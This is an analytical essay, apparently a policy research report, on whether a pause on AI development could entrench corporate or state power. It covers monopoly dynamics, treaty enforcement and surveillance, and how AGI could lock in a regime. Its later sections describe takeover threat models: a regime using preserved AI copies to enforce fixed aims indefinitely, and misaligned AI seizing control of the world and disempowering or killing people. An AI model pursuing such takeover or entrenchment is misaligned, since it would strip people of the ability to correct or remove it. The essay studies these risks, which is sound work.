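Unlike a dictator, a company does not need an heir, because it can continue after its directors retire and its shareholders sell. If one company owned the best AI that a pause allowed, and the law stopped everyone else from building anything better, it might keep its position for a very long time. But the pause would also stop that company from improving its AI, and AI companies have so far stayed ahead only by improving.

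### What happens to a leader that has to stop?

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe how AI development could produce a monopoly. A company with better AI than its rivals can use it to write code and do research, so it finishes its next model sooner, and that model speeds up the one after. Unless progress becomes much harder, the lead grows until nobody can compete. A cap on capability breaks this loop and stops the cost of entry from rising. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise more than 500-fold in five years.

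Rivals, meanwhile, could keep improving until they reached the cap, and they have usually caught up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 companies and laboratories had produced better models. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after it was founded.

Much of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Epoch AI's general measure of capability, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public tests may therefore make open models look better than they are, but even a ten-month gap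 is short compared with a thirty-year pause.

Prices fall quickly too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports from the underlying study that the cost falls by 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is new, but by only 32 per cent two years later. In a pause every permitted level would grow old, so the slower rate is the better guide, but even that rate cuts the cost nearly fivefold a year.

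A company that had to stop at the cap would therefore struggle to charge high prices for long. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, says closed models lead because they keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Under a cap, the leading company would run out of new tasks to offer.

### How a cap could protect the leader

All of this evidence comes from a world in which anyone with enough money may train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would change that by limiting the computation used in training, while letting existing models stay in use. By Epoch AI's estimates, training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as many operations as the treaty would allow, and training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 66 times as many, though the GPT-5 estimate is more speculative. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5, but a newcomer could not lawfully repeat even Kimi's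 training run. Rivals would then stay behind for as long as the extra computation used to train GPT-5 gave OpenAI an advantage.

More efficient training could eventually close the gap. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model as good as GPT-5 would fit under the cap after about four years. But the treaty would also restrict some of the research that makes training more efficient.

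A newcomer could start from the open-weight models already on people's computers, which nobody can recall. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a company could train DeepSeek-R1 on another 45 billion tokens before it needed approval under the treaty. So if a pause began now, the leading company would compete from the first day with free models several months behind its own. The bigger danger is a company with an unreleased model far better than anything on sale, because that lead could last for the whole pause.

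Licences could also shut out newcomers. Korinek and Vipra point out that the European Union's AI Act requires documentation and risk management that may burden small companies most. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend half. They also see a direct conflict between safety and competition, because releasing a model's weights is one of the best ways to help competitors but may be unacceptable if the model is dangerous.

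The draft treaty would also confine large groups of chips to monitored facilities, so most newcomers would have to rent space from the owners of those facilities. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold a little over 60 per cent of the world's cloud computing. Nvidia designed most AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured nearly all of the most advanced ones. Nvidia has a growing rival in Google. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. But Google already owns data centres and builds leading models, so its growth does little to open the market to small companies.

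The best-known AI developers might not be the winners either. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If approved data centres became scarce, their owners could decide which developers survived. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and could have used the contract to stifle it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected public records of ties among about 9,700 organisations, partly because of such dependencies. One worry they cite is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

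A pause would therefore make a monopoly in AI models harder to sustain if rivals could train up to the cap, but it could strengthen the companies that own the computers. Much would depend on details such as whether data centres had to serve all customers on equal terms. Korinek and Vipra discuss a rule of this kind for AI models, based on the way US law treats electricity companies. (The same data centres would also give power to whoever enforced the pause.)

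### How earlier monopolies ended

Some monopolies have lasted longer than any pause now under discussion.

| Company | Height of its power | Time on top | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Monopoly of English trade with Asia, then rule over much of India | About 230 years in trade, 100 in government | Parliament opened the trade to others in 1813 and 1833; the Crown took over its territory in 1858, after a rebellion |
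| Standard Oil | About 90% of US oil refining around 1880 | About 30 years | New oilfields and rivals cut its share to less than two-thirds; the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911 |
| AT&T | Most US telephones and nearly all long-distance calls | About 70 years | Microwave radio let rivals carry long-distance calls; AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984 to settle an antitrust case |

In each case the state finally ended the company's dominance, but competitors had often weakened the company or campaigned against it first. British merchants who wanted to trade with Asia lobbied for decades against the East India Company's privileges. Standard Oil was already losing market share when the court ruled.

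AT&T's history is the closest parallel to a pause with licences. When its main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of small telephone companies started up, and by 1907 they had about half the telephones in the United States. AT&T recovered by buying rivals and accepting regulation. Officials came to see telephone service as a natural monopoly, and their rules then protected AT&T from competition for decades. Its long-distance monopoly weakened when a new technology let outsiders bypass its wires. A pause would hold back the technology most likely to weaken an AI monopoly in the same way.

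### Would a company have to control the state?

History mostly suggests that a company's power can become permanent only if the company controls the government that could end it. Controlling a different government isn't enough. The East India Company governed Bengal and by the early 1800s commanded some 200,000 soldiers, but its charter came from Parliament in London. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and in the 1690s it had paid large bribes to protect its privileges. Even so, when it ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan, Parliament demanded more control over it in return.

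A company might also survive because the government cannot do without it. The US Defense Department opposed breaking up AT&T, arguing that national security depended on a single telephone network. That argument helped AT&T get a mild settlement in 1956, but it failed in the 1980s. A government that ran its tax offices, hospitals and army on one company's AI might be even more reluctant to act against that company. A pause would make this dependence easier to end, because officials would have years to switch to another supplier, and that supplier's models would no longer be falling further behind. The government could also take over the company. Mexico nationalised its oil industry in 1938, and Saudi Arabia had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980.

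The claim holds if "controls" includes preventing a government from acting. Even then, other countries could support competitors, as they did against Standard Oil. An international pause would weaken that check, because foreign governments would have promised not to train anything better.

If a company did control its government, that would help it escape antitrust law, but the government's enemies would become its enemies too. Market power would not protect it from coups and revolts, so its power could be permanent only if the regime were permanent.

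### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people might also lose control of their governments without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by oil revenue can neglect most citizens and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

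AI could weaken governments' dependence on their citizens everywhere, without anyone planning it. Businesses replace workers with AI because their competitors do. Wages then make up less of national income (in the United States their share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century), and governments rely more on taxing the profits of AI. Governments can then ignore citizens more easily, and automated police and armies make protest less effective. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people without jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

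They think the loss could be effectively irreversible, because the strikes, votes and revolts people would normally use to reverse it might no longer work. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", since countries that adopt them give up economic gains and may fall behind countries that do not.

A company could also gain influence over a state without bribery, by supplying much of its revenue. If one AI company supplied a third of a government's revenue, ministers would hesitate to break it up. But this dependence can also lead a government to take over the company, as governments did when they nationalised their oil industries.

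The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil in 1969, and it remained a democracy. Retired people in democracies do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because retirees vote. Citizens with real elections can therefore keep a good deal of influence after their labour loses value. The argument is more worrying for countries where elections are already weak.

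### How far could this go if AI stopped improving?

The AI allowed during a pause could replace a lot of work. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five US workers said AI now did tasks they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. Running day and night, those copies would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

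However, the number of hours AIs work doesn't measure how much useful work they do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If a pause stopped AI near this level, employers would still need people for many jobs, including most physical ones, so people would keep more of their bargaining power than if AI kept improving.

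Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model that makes this reply more precise. In the model, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. One explanation is that production still needs the tasks only people can do, so those tasks become more valuable as the others get cheaper. Once very few such tasks remain, too many people compete for them and pay falls. A cap on automation could keep wages high for the whole pause if it were set before the turning point, but would keep them low for just as long if it were set beyond it, and nobody knows where that point is.

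Automation would continue after a pause began, because companies need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and falling prices would make AI worth using for more tasks. Robots could also improve. Workers' position might therefore keep weakening for a decade or two after AI stopped advancing.

But a strike can be powerful even when few workers take part. If machines did 80 per cent of the work in a port and people did the rest, the port would still close when those people walked out. However, they might bargain only for themselves, as well-paid specialists often do, and leave everyone else with little leverage. Many people could therefore lose influence for a long time under a cap, but people would still have a way to win it back as long as the economy and the army could not run without human workers.

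## Could the power needed to enforce a pause become permanent?

A cap on AI protects workers' bargaining power only while someone enforces it. The enforcers have to find out how other people are using their computers and stop some of those uses, by force if necessary. Whether their authority could become permanent depends on how much power they need, who they answer to and whether anyone can take that power back.

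### What the enforcers could do

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is still in committee, would put a new cabinet department in charge of enforcement. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and officials would review each model before release. They could order a company to take a dangerous system off the internet, modify it or disable it. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation and its assets. Some of the people responsible could go to prison for up to 20 years, even if they had only been reckless. Sanders and Casar also propose a board of independent experts, which would only give advice.

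The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set up an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, and a technical body to run the system. Intelligence agencies and police would locate AI chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. A developer planning a training run large enough to need approval would have to show officials all its code and data, then get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of training AI. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips, and members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with action to disrupt it.

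| | US bill | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A cabinet department | The US and China, each with a veto |
| What officials check | Advanced models, before and after release | Chips, training runs and AI researchers |
| Strongest measures | Prison, loss of a company's licence and assets | Sanctions, denial of chips, disruption of projects |
| When the pause ends | When the department has safety rules and a review process (the ban on superintelligence has no end) | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

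Both proposals would leave officials a lot of discretion, although neither would create a world government, and neither the department nor the technical body would have an army. Reason points out that the US bill defines a forbidden "precursor" trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, though the bill also lists six such traits. Under the treaty, officials would have to treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The head of the technical body could also change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the Council's approval.

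Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a column hostile to the bill, warns that a department with these powers would become politicised. This worry seems reasonable, because the president can fire cabinet secretaries at will. A president planning to stay in office unlawfully could have the department approve a friendly company's models and hold up everyone else's. This would help with a self-coup, but the president would still need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

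### Are chips like uranium?

thedavidsj argues that strict control of the world's computing power would be draconian by any ordinary standard. Whoever ran it would be powerful both because the controls were severe and because so much depends on chips. Setting up such a system while democracy is in retreat would make it easier for a politician to exploit. The result could be worse than no future at all, in thedavidsj's view, because it might contain vast suffering and very little freedom.

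AI chips are a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The same chips might serve a hospital, a film studio or a dangerous training run, and officials can't tell which without knowing something about what the users are doing. Advocates of control often argue that governments already regulate uranium without oppressing anyone, but in large quantities uranium has only two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. Inspectors can therefore watch the uranium and leave everyone on the electric grid alone.

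thedavidsj spent many months looking for a technical method that would block only the riskiest uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. This is a serious objection from someone who knows the hardware well. It isn't an objection to every control, though, since thedavidsj accepts some export restrictions and some rules requiring companies to know who their customers are.

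Research on verification partly answers this question. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check a sample of chips for signs of a large undeclared training run. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They acknowledge that some of this technology does not exist yet and all of it would need safeguards against abuse.

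Scher and colleagues would start with the simpler question of whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. In principle, an inspector could answer it without reading anyone's conversations. They also chose a limit on unmonitored chips that very few private individuals would exceed. But they expect that, with present technology, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Most people's use of AI would pass through those facilities, so a government that corrupted the inspections might learn a great deal about its citizens.

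Once models already in use can automate AI research, checking for new training is no longer enough. Inspectors also have to look at the content of a model's work, which thedavidsj thinks nobody can do without invading privacy. Chips are like uranium in being fairly easy to find, since few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But inspectors need to know more about how chips are used than about how uranium is used, and this difference grows the later a pause begins.

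### Why a longer pause needs stronger enforcement

Controls on chips also weaken as researchers find ways to train the same AI with less compute. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stops and a secret project continues with a fraction *f* of the leader's compute, the project catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months. This is about 27 months with 10 per cent of the leader's compute and about 53 months with 1 per cent.

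These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the project with 1 per cent could need from under three years to nearly eight. Progress would probably slow if most researchers stopped and lost access to chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up again.

The same formula gives the largest share of the leader's compute that a secret project could have without catching up before the pause ends.

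| Length of pause | If the compute needed halves every 8 months | If it halves every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 50% |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 18% |
| 10 years | 0.003% | 3% |
| 30 years | About one part in 35 trillion | 0.003% |

Inspectors could miss quite a lot and still enforce a two-year pause. Enforcing a thirty-year pause would be hopeless at the present rate of progress. That projection assumes 45 halvings, and no trend is likely to continue for that long, but the table shows why those who want a long pause also want to restrict research. If research slows to a third of its pace, the same control over chips works for three times as long.

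Without restrictions on research, inspectors would have to keep tightening the limit on chips. If the leading developer used 100,000 H100s, then in a little over eight years sixteen would be enough to catch up, and sixteen is the most anyone could own unmonitored under the draft treaty. Eventually a gaming computer would be enough. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers, and they think doing so would be wrong even if it worked. They consider restricting research the lesser evil.

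But policing research could be worse than policing chips, because research is harder to see. A few clever people with some computing time may be enough to develop a new training method. Carlsmith thinks that surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret research, even within one country, quickly becomes "extremely scary in itself". Weaker surveillance might fail. The international ban on biological weapons had no effective means of verification, which allowed the Soviet Union to run an enormous weapons programme for years.

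Scher and colleagues hope that interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work will be enough to monitor the people with the skills to advance the most capable AI, because there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Most work for well-known companies and universities. But the estimate of their number is from 2025. If existing models can do much of the research, a person with ordinary skills and enough computing time might get results that used to require an expert, and there would be more people to monitor.

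A narrower law may not avoid this problem. Reason reports that Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. It would leave most AI development legal, but officials would have to know how companies do their research, which is harder to see than how many chips they own.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagined that a future invention might let almost anyone destroy civilisation, as if people could make nuclear weapons at home. Preventing this might require extremely effective policing of everyone. He described a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. Bostrom did not recommend building it straight away, and he recognised that a tyrant could misuse it. But if superintelligence ever became possible on home computers, a government determined to prevent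 it might see little alternative to such surveillance.

The investor Peter Thiel drew the opposite lesson in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, saying he feared that people frightened by AI, nuclear war and other dangers would accept a totalitarian world government in exchange for safety. His warning applies much better to a pause of several decades than to one of two years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident in controls on compute for at least a few years, but that secret research might make pauses lasting decades unworkable.

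### Why international enforcement concentrates power

Domestic regulators don't need to own powerful AI. Carlsmith compares them to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any. Companies could keep competing while showing their trade secrets to officials with no stake in the race. Those officials could still abuse their power to approve or refuse a model, but they would not control the most capable systems.

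Rival states have no neutral authority of this kind. If an American company had to convince an international body that its next model was safe, it would have to reveal how the model worked, and the US government would assume that some of the staff reported to Beijing. Leaked methods could then go straight into secret projects and shorten the pause. Each of the more obvious ways round this has a serious cost:

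- Governments could share all their secrets, but this pushes them towards a single joint project.
- They could refuse to approve anything new, but then the pause has no exit.
- One country or coalition could impose limits on everyone else, but it would need overwhelming power to do so.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. Carlsmith points out that the same coalition could enforce a pause, though Amodei wasn't proposing one. Carlsmith is particularly worried about enforcing restraint through military dominance, even by a democracy. A coalition strong enough to stop every rival from building advanced AI would face few outside checks if its politics went wrong.

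The draft treaty would divide power instead, since the United States and China could each veto any decision by the technical body. An official who tried to take over the world from inside that body would have no troops and would have to overcome both superpowers. Collusion between the two governments would be more dangerous. If both became dictatorships, each would have an interest in keeping chips away from dissidents and smaller countries, and could cite the treaty as a respectable reason for doing so. They would then have no strong outside enemy, much like the small group of totalitarian states that Bryan Caplan thought could be almost as stable as a single one. But they would still have to deal with each other and with plots, successions and unrest at home.

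How much force a pause needs also depends on what governments believe. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and eventually 10 per cent if both wait. The country has reason to race if its rival is racing. But if the rival waits, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so waiting may well be in the country's purely selfish interest.

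Two governments that accepted numbers like these would mainly need to reassure each other that they were complying, and inspectors can help with that without governing anyone. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would want to race regardless of what its rival did, and only pressure or force would stop it. So if the danger is real, convincing more governments of it would make a pause less likely to need an oppressive enforcer. If the danger isn't real, enforcing a pause will require more coercion, and that coercion will be less justified.

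Countries might also restrain each other without a central authority by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects, an idea Carlsmith takes from Hendrycks and colleagues (2025). This would give no single body permanent power, but it would be unstable, because it would stop working as soon as a country learned to protect its projects, and attacks on data centres could start a war.

### Making sure a pause can end

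In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett observed that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly or to turn into lasting bans. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, but bans on human cloning remain in place. Barnett considered an indefinite pause on AI much worse than a brief one, partly because an indefinite pause would require such strong global controls.

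Whether a pause turns into a permanent ban depends partly on what happens if legislators do nothing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another bill from Sanders, would stop the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted" to protect the public from AI. If Congress could not agree on that legislation, the moratorium would continue. With a sunset clause, the restriction would instead expire on a set date unless legislators renewed it.

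Sunset clauses have a mixed record. They give opponents a regular chance to end a policy, but don't guarantee that it will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft, took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The US Congress put an expiry date on many of the surveillance powers it created after the September 11 attacks, but made most of those powers permanent in 2006. A few others lapsed in 2020 after repeated renewals.

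A sunset clause can also end a pause too early. If a pause needed renewal every three years and had an 80 per cent chance each time, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. A permanent ban would be very unlikely, but the pause would also probably end before the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment research might need. One compromise would be to have the most intrusive powers, such as monitoring researchers, expire before the cap on training. Legislators could then let the surveillance lapse without immediately restarting the race.

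Vetoes raise a similar difficulty. Under the draft treaty, the Council can act only if all its members agree, so neither superpower could tighten the rules for long against the other's wishes. But either could also refuse to loosen them, keeping the whole world under the cap, perhaps because it feared losing the race that would otherwise follow. If the cap had an expiry date, either government could instead end the pause by refusing to renew it. Adding more members would make both collusion and agreement harder.

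The conditions for ending a pause matter as much as who applies them. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for, among other things, an established consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work. They say that leaders might also require progress against unemployment and the concentration of power. These goals are sensible, but it is easy to dispute whether they have been met. A ruler who had gained from the pause could always say that the experts still disagreed. If the conditions included an end to concentrated power, the people holding that power might have to certify that it had ended.

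Carlsmith warns against requiring near-proof of safety and prefers approval in stages, with known tests for each new level of capability. The authority would then get used to granting approvals. Officials could still make the tests too hard, or quietly relax them for a favoured developer, so it would help to publish the tests and let courts or other outsiders review the decisions. Staged approval would be much easier to arrange within one country than between rival states, which keep secrets from each other.

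Military exemptions would undermine all of this. Like the secret project in the earlier calculation, an exempt military laboratory with a tenth of the leading company's compute could catch up in about 27 months, and then be ahead of every civilian developer for the rest of the pause. The draft treaty applies its training caps to governments as well as companies, but the caps would be hard to enforce on armies, which are the organisations least willing to admit foreign inspectors. If some exemption is unavoidable, letting armed forces use existing models in secret would be safer than letting them train better ones. It would also be safer to count their chips in the same international inventory as everyone else's.

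Privacy-preserving checks help most with data centres. A device that reports only whether a large training run is under way reveals much less to a corrupt official than full access to the computers would. It doesn't protect the researchers whom officials interview or watch. They need legal protection, such as a rule that nobody may use information from AI inspections in other investigations. This rule would directly address mission creep, but its strength would depend on the courts that apply it.

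Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and requiring them to be open about their work. This protects better against one ambitious official or agency than against a government that already controls the courts, the police and the press, because under such a government the bodies would be independent in name only.

### Time to build checks on power

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian could misuse parts of their treaty, including central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is much more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, whereas a pause would give societies time to decide how to govern it first. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear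 research without having become a dictatorship.

That last point is only partly reassuring, because nuclear inspectors have never had to monitor a technology that most of the population uses every day. But the precedent shows that an authority can keep serious powers for half a century without using them to take over.

Carlsmith argues that even governments that doubt the risk of extinction might join a pause, because each would gain some assurance that no rival was about to achieve military supremacy. Legislatures could use the time to require audits of military AI, limit armed robots and give courts access to technical experts.

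The timing helps such efforts, because a pause needs the least enforcement in its early years. At the usual rate of progress, even a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would not catch up during the first two years. Governments could therefore begin with light controls on large data centres, as in the staged version of the treaty, which starts with transparency and trust-building measures. They could put checks on the enforcers before deciding whether the pause needed stronger powers. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, so a short pause could bring much of the benefit without the worst of the surveillance.

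But a short pause might not be enough. Scher and colleagues think five years could reduce the risk substantially but might still leave the alignment problem unsolved. Governments would then have to either end the pause while superintelligence was still dangerous or create the much stronger enforcement that a longer pause needs. Time also helps only if the people in power allow others to use it. A government that was already weakening its courts would be unlikely to spend the first two years building checks on itself, and it would have the inspectors' reports from the start.

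## What could superintelligence make permanent that weaker AI could not?

A government that used a pause for its own ends would still need soldiers, who might refuse orders, and successors, who might abandon its aims. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how more advanced AI could end that dependence and keep a government or other institution pursuing the same aims for millions of years. They assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Today's models can't, so a pause begun now would probably prevent the full version of this lock-in, but a pause that allowed AGI would not.

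They don't think the argument needs superintelligence, and suspect that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. Superintelligence would mostly help a power reach a position where it could entrench itself. It could quickly give that power a decisive lead over everyone else, along with other useful technologies such as a cure for ageing.

### Preserving values without loss

Past rulers could only write down their aims or teach them to their heirs, and writing leaves a lot out. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about moral problems that later technology created. With AGI, a founder could store a whole mind instead. It might be an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founder or, if anyone learns to make one, a working digital copy of the founder's brain. Later officials could start it up and ask it about situations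 nobody had foreseen.

Computers could keep such a mind unchanged for an extremely long time. Suppose each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. A computer could store every bit five times and reset all five copies daily to whatever value most of them hold. An error would then last only if at least three of a bit's five copies flipped on the same day. After a billion years, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) stored this way would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of containing a lasting error.

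Fires and earthquakes destroy whole computers, so the regime would also need copies in different places. Suppose each of five sites had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its copy on a given day, and someone always replaced a lost copy by the next day. The chance of ever losing all five at once in a billion years would be about 0.04 per cent. This assumes that the losses are unrelated, which they wouldn't be in a world war or a campaign of sabotage, and that someone keeps making new computers the whole time.

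### Getting AI to carry them out

Preserving a constitution doesn't help its founder if the AI enforcing it has other aims. Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a founder who already ruled the world would face an easier alignment problem than today's AI companies do. The AI would need only human-level ability, and it could be slow and expensive because the founder could ban faster rivals. Its values wouldn't have to match the founder's exactly. An AI that mostly shared them and never had to hand over power might preserve them better than fifty generations of human heirs.

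Even a well-aligned AI's aims might change as it learned about the world. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experience can alter them. If the same is true of AI, storing it safely is not enough to preserve its aims.

The stored copies matter most here. The regime could keep an original that had never done any work and so had never had a chance to drift. To settle a hard question, it would start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. If the answers depended on the order, something would have gone wrong. MacAskill compares consulting these copies to judges summoning the ghosts of the framers of the US Constitution to ask what they had meant. The regime could also frequently reset ordinary AI workers to a tested state, and place any that needed long experience under less experienced copies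 with the power to stop them.

Voting among copies of one mind would remove many random errors. If each of eleven copies has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. However, the copies probably share the same flaws. If a misleading argument fools all of them in 1 per cent of cases, adding more copies will not bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

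A very cautious regime could keep its AI away from any argument that seemed to change the AI's values. It could also forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that fewer new situations arose. These measures would make drift much less likely, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope few institutions would want them.

### Preventing disruption

Suppose such an institution dominates the world and wants to keep doing so. AI does every job essential to its survival, so nobody can bring it down by going on strike or refusing to shoot. Opponents would have to attack it, and it could make enough loyal AI systems to outnumber them.

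The institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and AGI might make the world far richer. The institution might also need much less surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised.

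Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Toby Ord estimates the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Even at that level of risk, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. One run by AI should do better, because the AI would not catch diseases or depend on crops, and nuclear power could keep it running through years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

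Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could give up growth and new technology. To last for trillions of years, it would have to settle space, where it might meet aliens with armies. Aliens aside, they think stability for that long is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

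These figures are about whether such an institution is feasible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that anyone is likely to build one, and their main claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and arm it. They regard their arguments about storage and defence against disruption as solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, because they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might change.

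### Rulers who never die and subjects who never object

MacAskill's essay for Forethought adds further mechanisms, including immortality. He imagines that Stalin could copy his own mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without interference from abroad, such a regime might last indefinitely.

A long life would help a ruler much less without the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that an end to ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, because most dictators lose power in other ways before they die of old age.

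A regime could also design its population. If most future minds are AI, whoever makes those minds can choose their desires, and parents or governments might eventually be able to do the same for children. A dictator might then not need surveillance, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. The same technology could entrench ideas in a democracy. If moral progress happens partly because young people reject what their elders believe, it might stop once each generation can decide the beliefs of the next. People might also alter their own minds, for instance to make their faith in a religion or party unshakeable.

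New inventions have often upset the existing order. MacAskill expects this to end if civilisation reaches technological maturity, the point at which it has made essentially every important discovery. Superintelligent advisers would also help rulers foresee crises and avoid mistakes. The end of disruptive inventions is the clearest difference between superintelligence and the AI that a pause would leave in use. A ruler with today's models might get better advice, but would still face whatever scientists invent in the next thousand years.

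A single power without rivals is the mechanism that matters most for the whole world. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a forecaster writing as nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The figure rests largely on gut estimates and does not cover how long the group would keep control.

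Several powers could also divide the world permanently if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this might happen in space, where whoever settled a star system first might keep it indefinitely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse add that AI might let a country bind itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt its own people. Rivals who believed such commitments would have good reason to leave one another alone, however badly each treated its citizens.

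### If the AI has its own aims

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI would more likely rule the world than let politics carry on as before. It might kill everyone or leave people alive without power, and MacAskill expects it would go on building a civilisation of its own.

If a misaligned AI took control, no human faction could reverse the outcome. Under a human dictator, a general might still rebel or an heir might have doubts. A misaligned AI could also have doubts, or its goals could drift, but there would be no particular reason for them to drift back towards what people want.

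### Which causes of collapse would remain?

The table takes the past causes of regimes' falls, together with disruptive new technology.

| Cause | Does pre-superintelligent AI weaken it? | Could superintelligence remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by a foreign power | Little, if rivals have similar AI | Yes, if one power rules the world or defence always beats attack |
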